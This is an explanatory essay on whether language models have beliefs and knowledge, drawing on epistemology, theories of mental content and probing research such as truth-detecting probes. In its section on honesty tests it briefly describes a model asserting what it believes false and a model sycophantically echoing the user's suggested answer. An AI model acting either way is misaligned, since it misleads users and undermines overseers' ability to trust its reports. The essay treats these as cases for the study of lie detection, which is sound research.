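# Knowledge and belief in language models: content, reliability and warrant

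## Belief, knowledge and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People who build and study these programs often say that a model knows one fact or doesn't know another. Whether such a remark is ever literally true depends on two separate questions. The first is whether anything inside the model is about the world, so that the model could have a belief with a particular content. The second is whether such a belief, if the model has it and it is true, is well enough grounded to be knowledge. Philosophers of mind have mostly worked on the first question, by studying what gives a state its content, while epistemologists, who study knowledge, have worked on the second.

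Suppose a user asks a language model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it correctly answers "Canberra". Many people think the capital is Sydney. Freiberger (2025) uses the same question in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* to illustrate how a mistake that is common in a model's training text might resurface in its answers, though she adds that any decent model gets capitals right. Does the model in this example know that Canberra is the capital?

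### Belief and truth

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, the word in this sense implies neither doubt nor active reflection. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia believes it even while she is thinking about something else. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person hopes for what another doubts.

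The content of a state is what the state is about and how it represents things as being. In the example, the content is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. For a language model, a belief is a state with content that the model treats as true when it answers, reasons and acts. Answering "Canberra" once is weak evidence of such a state. If the same model is asked to plan a visit to the Australian parliament and books the traveller a week in Sydney, that casts doubt on whether it treats the proposition as true.

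Belief in this sense also requires having settled the question in one's own mind, and theories of knowledge usually concern this settled attitude. A spectator who rates the home team as favourites has some confidence that they will win, but she has not settled whether they will. Truth does not depend on what anyone can find out. If a coin lands heads and nobody ever looks, it is still true that it landed heads.

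### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

True belief alone seems too cheap to be knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William tosses a coin and is convinced, for no reason at all, that it will come up tails. It does. William was right, yet he did not know. To exclude lucky guesses, philosophers added a condition, and the result is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

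1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

A belief is justified in this sense if it has a good basis. S need not have defended the belief or be able to defend it; most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to argue for it. The analysis is often presented as the traditional one, with roots in Plato's *Theaetetus*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls its supposed wide acceptance "a bit of a convenient fiction", because the people who spelled it out were mainly its twentieth-century critics.

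The most influential of those critics was Edmund Gettier, whose *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if she is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from P, and accepts Q for that reason, she is also justified in believing Q.

Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he does not know it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has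 strong evidence for the premise from which he deduced it, so he meets all three conditions. Yet he does not know that the conclusion is true, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket and it is true because of the coins in his own.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* points out that evidence about the world almost never guarantees truth, so trying to block the case by requiring justification that does would leave people knowing next to nothing about the world. Most epistemologists therefore accept that justification can fall short of certainty and coexist with luck. They have proposed many repairs since 1963, but none has won general acceptance.

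"Know" may also have a looser sense that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and the natural reply is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Research on language models has often used something close to this sense. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common procedure that credits a model with a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". The paper also notes that a model may answer "Berlin" there but "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded. The procedure is therefore weaker even than Hawthorne's loose sense, since a student who switched cities with the wording would hardly count as believing either answer. The Canberra model easily passes such a test, but that leaves open whether it has knowledge in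 the stronger sense.

### Internalism and externalism

Epistemologists disagree about what can make a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on factors internal to the believer, so if two thinkers are exactly alike internally, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes two versions of internalism, which Feldman and Conee call accessibilism and mentalism in *Internalism Defended*. Accessibilists count as internal only what a thinker can find by reflection or introspection, while mentalists count her mental states generally, whether or not she can access them. The best-known externalist view is process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the kind of process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs.

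Laurence BonJour describes Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters who has no evidence that he has the power or that anyone could have it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but he has no other evidence for it. BonJour expected readers to find the belief unjustified, and many do. Amia Srinivasan has answered with a case meant to support the opposite verdict. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. She cannot say what gave him away, but she is right because she picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows, and that her belief is justified. Other externalists no longer claim that Norman's belief is justified, only that he may have knowledge without justification. The examples alone do not settle the dispute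 between externalists and their opponents.

A model that names capitals reliably, with no information about why it is reliable, resembles Norman in one respect. But it is unclear what "internal" should mean for a model. Philosophers of mind often count everything inside a creature's body as internal, including the acidity of its blood. Epistemologists treat that acidity as external because nobody can detect it by reflection. A model's stored numbers are inside the machine, but the model may be unable to report on them. The candidates for justification that Fierro and colleagues collect from the technical literature raise the same question. One is a chain of reasoning that the model writes out, which an internalist could perhaps accept as accessible to the model. Another is tracing an answer back to particular training documents, which the researcher can do and the model ordinarily cannot.

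### The word "warrant"

Smith's belief about the coins is true and justified but still lacks something needed for knowledge. In the preface to one of his books on the subject, Alvin Plantinga uses the name "warrant" for whatever it is that, in sufficient quantity, makes a true belief knowledge. This definition leaves open whether warrant is reliability, the absence of luck or something else, so a reader can accept it and still reject Plantinga's own theory of warrant. Boyce and Plantinga argue in *Proper Functionalism* that a belief has warrant when properly functioning faculties produce it in the kind of environment they were designed for, under a design that aims at truth and is likely to achieve it.

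Other writers use "warrant" differently. Some epistemologists say "warranted" where others say "justified". The literature on entitlement, surveyed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, concerns beliefs whose warrant does not come from other beliefs. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) uses "epistemic warrant" for the support a user has for relying on a particular recommendation. It grades that support by whether it holds only in a narrower version of the user's situation, throughout that situation, or beyond it.

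From here on, "warrant" means whatever must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. The term is Plantinga's, but using it here does not assume his theory of warrant. A belief is justified if it has a good basis, whether or not it is true. Smith's belief is justified but lacks warrant.

### How a model arrives at "Canberra"

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection carries a number, its weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers set these numbers in two stages. During pretraining, the network works through an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far:

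P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training on sentences that name Canberra as the capital raises the probability of "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", and training on sentences that name Sydney lowers it. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about Australia's capital, it might continue with another quiz question.

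In post-training, developers turn the base model into one that converses. They train it on example prompts paired with good responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of its outputs. These rankings favour true answers only to the extent that the rankers prefer them and can recognise them.

The weights ordinarily stay fixed when a user asks a question. The program converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers, where a mechanism called attention lets information from one token affect the numbers for another. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", which should lead to a high probability for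 "Louisiana" and a low one for "banana".

The program still has to choose a token, a step called sampling, then append it and run the network again for the next one. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes takes a less probable one. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes a factual question for which the training data might contain both 1,611 metres, the correct figure, and 1,622. At temperature zero the model always gave the correct figure, but a slight change in the prompt could make it always give the wrong one. Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can affect the answer.

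Training a system to predict words does not mean that it only predicts words and therefore believes nothing. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. The training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does, and post-training adds objectives of its own. A model's beliefs also cannot be read directly off its next-token probabilities without further argument. After "The capital of Australia is", some of the probability goes to words such as "a" or "located", which are compatible with the capital being Canberra. Fierro and colleagues therefore define belief as high confidence in a proposition relative to its rivals. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue for an account on which next-token probabilities do determine how strongly a model believes something.

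### Two questions about one answer

To a reader, the word "Canberra" on the screen refers to a city. The model's weights and activations are all numbers, and it is not obvious why a pattern among them should be about the city itself and not just about the word "Canberra" and the words that tend to appear with it in text. Theories of content explain this in competing ways, by appeal to causal connections, functions or the role a state plays in the whole system.

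Suppose some theory settles this and the model does believe that Canberra is the capital. We still need to know what would make that belief warranted. Imagine two models that both answer "Canberra". One learned capitals from atlases and government pages. The other learned them from a table in which a software fault had shuffled the capitals at random but happened to leave Australia with the right one. A reliabilist can fault the second model's belief because learning capitals from that table yields mostly false beliefs. If the two models are alike in every internal respect that matters, an internalist may have to grant that their beliefs are equally justified and attribute the difference to luck, as in Smith's case.

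The shuffled table belongs to the model's training history, which is the data, feedback and weight changes that gave the model its present state. An answer also has a production history, which consists of the prompt, the internal computation and the choice of words in that one run. "Causal history can" mean either, and the two can differ in quality. Suppose the user writes, "It's Canberra, isn't it?" A well-trained model with a strong tendency to agree replies "Canberra", but would have replied "Sydney" if the user had suggested that. Its training gave it a good basis for the answer, but it did not use that basis. A model trained on the shuffled table, however, might answer from an accurate atlas page that the user has pasted into the prompt. The histories overlap, since training also instilled the tendency to agree with users and the ability to use a pasted page.

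Human cases have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Arthur, who has two justified beliefs that together entail a third claim, but who comes to believe that claim through wishful thinking. He has excellent grounds for it but does not use them, so his belief is unjustified. Reliabilists take such cases to show that justification depends on what caused or sustains a belief, not only on the thinker's present mental states.

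### The question for honesty tests

Honesty here means not saying what one believes to be false, which is different from being accurate. A model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney is mistaken if it believes that, but dishonest if it believes the capital is Canberra.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends an approach that does not appeal to belief. It treats "The capital of France is Paris" as a knowledge claim regardless of what is going on inside the model, and critics can fault an output for claiming more than the available evidence supports, as when a model with no tracking data outputs that a package will arrive on Tuesday. This approach works for unsupported assertions, but it cannot distinguish the two "Sydney" answers, because they differ only in what the model believes.

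A tester therefore needs some evidence of belief apart from the answer under test. Asking the model again may not provide it, because later answers can mislead about earlier states. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which Luo and colleagues had a model choose a secret concept and answer questions about it. At various turns, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had chosen. The replies drifted as the game went on, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's belief was changing. The paper suggests instead that the model may never have settled on a concept, in which case each reply shows only what it favoured when asked. The replies alone fit both explanations. This leaves open whether a test of honesty should consider only what a model says and how consistently it says it, or also how the answer came about.

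## What makes an internal state about something

A model can believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia only if something inside it is about Canberra. It is hard to explain how this could be true of a system that receives only text. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared such a system to someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each string she looks up leads only to more strings, so she never learns what any of them refers to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises it again for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

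The best-known version of this worry is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus does not know what the messages mean, since nothing connects its signals to coconuts or anything else on land. They also expected it to fail to answer questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so the objection has to rest on the missing connection rather than on bad answers.

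Training on images and sounds does not obviously connect a model's internal states to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to the sight and sound of dogs, but these links only join some of its internal states to others. Links between words, or between a word and a database entry, have the same limitation. The relation that needs explaining is referential grounding, which makes a representation about a thing in the world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

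A theory of what makes an internal state about something must not assume that anything already has meaning, and it must allow for misrepresentation. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never be false, and no model could mistakenly believe that Australia's capital is Sydney.

### Causal and informational theories

Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably go together. Fred Dretske made this idea precise in 1981. On his definition, a state carries the information that p if and only if, given suitable background conditions,

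P(p | the state occurs) = 1

Information in this sense cannot be false, so Dretske distinguished the information a state carries on a particular occasion from what the state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that he held that a state represents that p if it carries the information that p at the end of a learning period. The state can later occur when p is false, in which case it misrepresents.

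Jerry Fodor objected that the learning period does not solve the problem. Suppose a child learns to go into a certain state when she sees a dog, and one dark night a fox puts her into it. If a fox would also have done so during the learning period, the state guaranteed at most that a dog or a fox was there. In that case, the child has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem: if everything that can cause a state contributes to its content, apparent errors count as correct representations.

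Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, ranks the causes of a thought. Zebras cause people to have zebra thoughts, and so do mules painted to look like zebras, but the mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras lost the power to cause zebra thoughts, the painted mules would lose it too, but if people learned to spot the paint, zebras would still cause zebra thoughts. The thought is therefore about zebras, and a person is mistaken when a painted mule causes it.

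Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the informational condition. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations. The probes predicted whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

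A probe can extract information that the model does not use. The activations might only record the moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from them. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations to match a different board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses the states the probes found. Later work by Lin and colleagues suggests that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules. This makes it less like a human player, but the editing result still holds.

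An Othello position follows from the moves in the prompt, but a question about Canberra doesn't establish that the city is a capital, so that information has to come from training text. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the worry that models lack a causal connection to what they represent. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text shapes the model. They add that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other; a fall in air pressure causes both. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare models to people who have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have said or written.

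Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that the indirect route is reliable enough, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment that gives some reason to think a model can represent more than the text itself. Shai and colleagues trained models to predict the next item in sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The models' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, although the training data contained only the sequences. The processes were artificial and far simpler than the world behind ordinary text, so the experiment shows only that prediction can lead a model to represent hidden causes.

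Fodor's condition is harder to meet. The city of Canberra affects a model's states only through text that names it. If the word "Canberra" lost its power to produce a certain state, the city would lose its power too. But if people had written all the same sentences about an imaginary city, the word would still produce the state. The city's power to produce the state therefore seems to depend on the word's, which suggests that the state is about the word. However, Goldstein and Levinstein report that Lindsey and colleagues traced the computations of one commercial model and found the same internal features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. A state that words in several languages can produce is less likely to be about any one of those words. But the city would still affect the state only through text, and it is unclear whether Fodor would accept that.

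### Teleosemantics

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander explain error in terms of function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for doing that. On teleosemantic theories, an internal state can likewise have the function of indicating something, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

Neander, Millikan and Papineau disagree about how a state's function determines its content. Toads have visual states that fire in response to small, dark, moving objects and trigger a snap of the tongue. Selection favoured these states because such objects were often edible flies. Neander holds that the states represent what they have the function of responding to, which is something small, dark and moving, so a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has represented the pellet correctly. Millikan holds that they represent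 what has to be present for the snapping to perform its function, which is food, so on her view the toad is wrong about the pellet. Papineau applies a similar idea to beliefs, whose content he takes to be the condition under which the actions they prompt would satisfy the believer's desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that training a language model is similar enough to natural selection to satisfy teleosemantics. They grant that genetic mutations are random while training moves the weights in the direction that lowers prediction error. But they see no reason why this difference should matter, since either process sets a standard against which a state can succeed or fail.

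However, a standard for whether a state succeeds does not by itself provide a standard for whether it is true. If training selected a state only because it helped predict the next word, its function may concern only words. As with the toad, several descriptions fit what the process favoured, and the state's content depends on which one is right.

### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Structural theories generalise this idea. Let f be a function that pairs each internal state with a thing in the world. The states correspond structurally to the things if, for some internal relation R and external relation S,

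R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds

R and S can be quite different relations. In a rat's hippocampus, certain cells are active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The two relations here are joint activity between cells and closeness between places.

Such correspondences are far too easy to find for them to be enough. Williams gives the example of distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain that happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Following Nicholas Shea, he therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

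1. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in colour in a way that matches something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to their colours.
2. The system's success at its tasks must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Rats plausibly meet this condition if they use the pattern of joint activity to find short routes.

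Misrepresentation is then a mismatch between internal structure and the world. If two of the rat's cells are active together although a wall separates the places they represent, the rat has the layout wrong and may take a bad route. Shea's theory relies on history as well as structure, because what counts as success depends on which past outcomes helped to establish or preserve the behaviour, through evolution, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival.

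Researchers have found many correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional space of perceived colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes that recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples pairing names of red shades with their numerical colour codes, and the model could then predict codes for blues.

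Williams warns that these findings have a rival explanation. Words for similar colours also occur in similar sentences, so a model that mirrored only the statistics of colour words would also resemble the space of colours. Researchers need to know whether the model exploits its resemblance to the colours or to the word statistics to decide between the explanations.

There is some evidence for the first of his two conditions. Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer a question about Poland's capital after seeing an example about France. In certain layers, the model adds a vector to its activations that changes its leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing a different prompt, it often shifted the answer from another country towards that country's capital, such as from China towards Beijing. The intervention had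 no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it made the capital more probable without making it the model's answer. Even so, the result suggests that relations between activations can play a causal role in a model, though it does not establish what those relations correspond to.

### What training selects for

Teleosemantics and Shea's structural theory both make content depend on what training rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it may perform by doing so. Predicting tokens is a task about language. But developers who fine-tune a model on people's rankings often instruct the rankers to favour truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements. A false answer then fails by a standard that involves the world, as misrepresentation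 requires. The model need not be right most of the time. A prey animal may often represent a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm harms it much less than a missed attack.

Williams draws a sharper contrast with pretraining. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to produce the most probable next word. Pretraining rewards probable words, so it favors true statements only to the extent that they are also probable. But when human raters mark an answer down because it is false, its falsehood helps explain why the model becomes less likely to give it.

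Raters can reward only what they take to be true, so one could conclude that a fine-tuned model's function is to say what raters believe. Defenders of the world-involving reading can reply that raters' beliefs about capitals are mostly true because of what the capitals are, so the facts still help explain which answers survived training, much as flies help explain why toads snap at dark specks. This reply is weaker for subjects where raters have no good way to check answers, because training may have selected for what sounds right. The case for a truth-stating function would therefore have to be made subject by subject.

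The function of a whole model does not determine the content of each state inside it. Williams allows that a pretrained model might represent real geography as a step towards predicting words. For example, to continue a text by someone with poor geography, it might start from the actual capitals and then change its answer to a false one. Equally, a fine-tuned model might rely on word statistics. To find out which a model uses, he proposes an experiment with countries such as Australia and Nigeria, which occur in text more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. Researchers could alter the model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then the word associations, and see which change improves its performance more. They should measure a pretrained model's performance by how probable its words are, and a fine-tuned model's by whether its answers are true.

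The closest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find directions in two models' activations that encoded latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations away from a city's true position, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true position helped only slightly. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues scored the models on true answers rather than probable ones, although both models had only been pretrained. Williams also notes that they did not test the rival pattern of word associations, which might have mattered just as much.

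Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models without fine-tuning. Examples in a prompt, such as colour names paired with colour codes, can set a task whose standard of success lies outside language. They count this as learning, even though the weights stay fixed and the effects disappear when the conversation ends. Pretraining on game moves might also give a model the function of predicting legal moves. But they deny that images alone are enough. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but they find nothing in its training that gave it a world-involving function. Their blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, notes that models have since become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. By their own argument, what matters is whether training rewards these systems for being right about the world.

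Goldstein and Levinstein think models satisfy informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic conditions well enough to provide strong evidence of representation, though not yet of belief. They accept that a system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They also acknowledge contrary results, such as models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" but cannot answer when given B and asked for A. Their survey makes a persuasive case against the claim that no theory could allow a language model to represent the world. It is less decisive about what models represent, because the same activations can carry information about words, authors' opinions and cities at once.

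### Adapting the theories, or starting from public language

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that philosophers should adapt existing theories of content before applying them to AI. Philosophers developed these theories with humans in mind, and some of the conditions may describe only how humans come to refer to things. Cappelen and Dever would look for the more general condition behind the human one. For instance, a theory of names might require each speaker to intend to use a name as others do, but a machine might meet the underlying requirement without that intention. This approach avoids ruling machines out merely because they aren't human, but it needs an independent way to tell which conditions are specific to humans. Otherwise, one could drop any condition that models fail to meet.

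In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states with content, because the words already belong to a public language. He draws partly on Gareth Evans's account of names, in which people who know a thing sustain the practice of naming it and others can join in. For example, someone who has only overheard the name "Canberra" can use it to refer to the city. If a model can join the practice too, what it writes using the name is about Canberra, whatever its activations represent.

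Grindrod's approach may explain why it makes sense to call the answer true, but it does not explain how the model could believe it, and honesty depends on belief.

### Do the theories presuppose what they explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main theories of mind cannot explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything. In Wu's demanding sense of representation, a state must stand for something, the system must use the state in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. Networks have states that compress statistical patterns in their data, but Wu leaves open whether any of these states are representations in this sense.

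On Wu's view, teleosemantics can explain what a toad's states represent, but not how toads, or their ancestors, came to have representations at all. Wu accepts that natural selection operates without any representation. But selection gives a state content only if other parts of the organism use it to guide behaviour, and Wu thinks this kind of use already belongs to a representing system. Wu finds the same gap in Shea's requirement that a state belong to a suitable architecture, and in Dretske's learning period, during which a system must already have the structure that lets it acquire a function.

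The strength of this objection depends on how one describes the use. A teleosemanticist can say, without mentioning content, that a nerve signal triggers the toad's tongue and that the snap feeds the toad only when food is there. If that description is enough, representation arises from parts that do not represent, and the account is not circular. Wu would need to show that the description leaves out something essential. The same choice arises for Othello-GPT. Editing its activations changed its moves, and one can read this as sensitivity to the board or to a position in a statistical space. Wu's objection gives a reason not to infer content merely because a theory designed for animals seems to fit, but it does not show that models lack content.

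### Swampman and weights assembled by chance

Donald Davidson described the best-known test of theories that rely on history. In his thought experiment, lightning destroys his body as he stands beside a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write what look like philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, since it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words, since it never learned them. Many readers find this hard to accept of something that behaves exactly as Davidson would have.

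Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights as a trained model's. Given the same prompt and the same random choices in sampling, both sets of weights produce the same activations and the same answer, "Canberra".

On teleosemantic theories, the chance-made weights give rise to no content, because no process selected them for anything. Millikan, Papineau and Neander accept the same result for Swampman. Papineau defends this by comparing teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. The theory is about what content actually is, so an imaginary counterpart that lacks the underlying nature does not refute it, however similar it seems.

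On Shea's theory, the verdict is the same at first, but it could change if developers found the file and fine-tuned it on ratings for truthfulness, because the resulting model could begin to acquire world-involving functions. On a purely structural theory, the chance-made weights would have content immediately, since all the internal relations are the same. But without appealing to history, that theory would need another way to exclude the asteroids.

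Informational theories differ on whether the chance-made weights have content. On Dretske's version they have none, because they had no learning period. A version that considers only present correlations gives a mixed result. If the file duplicated Othello-GPT, its activations would still vary with the board position, since the moves in the prompt determine both. But if the file duplicated a model that can name Australia's capital, its answer would carry no information about which city is the capital. Had the capital been Melbourne, a trained model would probably have learned "Melbourne", while the random numbers would have been the same. On Fodor's theory, content depends on what would cause a state, not on what did cause it, and Fodor was willing to credit Swampman with thoughts. On his theory, then, the trained and chance-made weights should either both have content about the city or both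 lack it.

No probe or series of questions could distinguish these two sets of weights. Anyone who accepts a historical theory must therefore know or assume something about a model's training before reading its activations as beliefs about Canberra. In practice nobody doubts that a model's weights came from training, but what the training rewarded is often uncertain. A developer might fine-tune a model for truthfulness and hardly change the weights that produce "Canberra", because the answer was already right. On Williams's account, whether the same computation is correct may then depend on the facts about Australia, whereas before it depended only on what people tend to write.

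## When an internal state counts as a belief

A language model continuing a story about a confused tourist may need an internal state with the content that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the tourist thinks so. The model need not believe this, and may answer "Canberra" when the story ends and a user asks about the capital. Models may also represent what a document claims, what a user seems to assume and what would follow from a supposition. A theory of content can explain what these states are about, but not why only some of them are beliefs.

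People can represent something without believing it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues compare imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant with believing it. Both are false, but only the belief is defective for being false. Carrying information is not enough for belief either. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs.

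Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires. Some look at the role a state plays inside the model, others at the function the state acquired through training, and others only at how the whole system tends to behave.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Researchers can measure how strongly a person believes something by paying her for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who announces the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who is 80% confident can expect 84 cents if she announces 0.8 but only 80 cents if she claims to be certain, so she expects to earn more by being honest. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this won't work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can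 read and change a model's activations very precisely. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model, as states that mark sentences as true or false and help to determine the output. They give four criteria for these states, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state is mostly right on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would allow for a model misled by its training data, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. Requiring truth comes close to making reliability a condition of belief.

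To be coherent, a state that marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true must mark its negation as false, and rewording a sentence must not change how the state marks it. The state should also cover combinations of sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true or false, it should do the same for the two joined by "and".

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work for cities, numbers, animals and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because researchers want to learn what a model believes about subjects where they don't already know the answers. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way, and would then have beliefs in a sense, but no single belief-like representation. Marks and Tegmark (2023) provide some weak evidence that models work this way. They found that the direction in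 activation space separating true from false sentences about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings.

Finally, use requires that the model rely on the state to determine its output, in a way that suits a belief. A state could meet the other three criteria and fail this one. For example, suppose a pattern in one layer of a model is high for true sentences and low for false ones. It correctly classifies nearly all settled facts, reverses when a sentence is negated, and works equally well for geography, arithmetic and biology, but no later computation depends on it. If researchers switch the pattern for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from high to low, the model still answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital, and still books a hotel there for someone visiting parliament. The pattern therefore doesn't count as the model's belief, even though it carries information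 about what is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give a human parallel. Someone has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices, so she predicts the opposite of whatever he says. Her forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on information from him, but they are not his beliefs, since he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

### How a probe is meant to find beliefs

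Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labelled examples to look for beliefs. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, ran them through the language model OPT 6.7b, and trained probes to tell from the activations alone whether each statement was true. To check whether a probe generalised to new subjects, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

This method requires researchers to know in advance which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do without labels. They reasoned that a state that marks truth should have a property that few others share, which is that if it is high for one answer to a yes-no question, it should be low for the opposite answer. They wrote out each question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻), and recorded the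 activations for both. From each activation they subtracted the average for its group, so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe turns the adjusted activation φ(x) into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Training sets θ and b, and the function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The aim is to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

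L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

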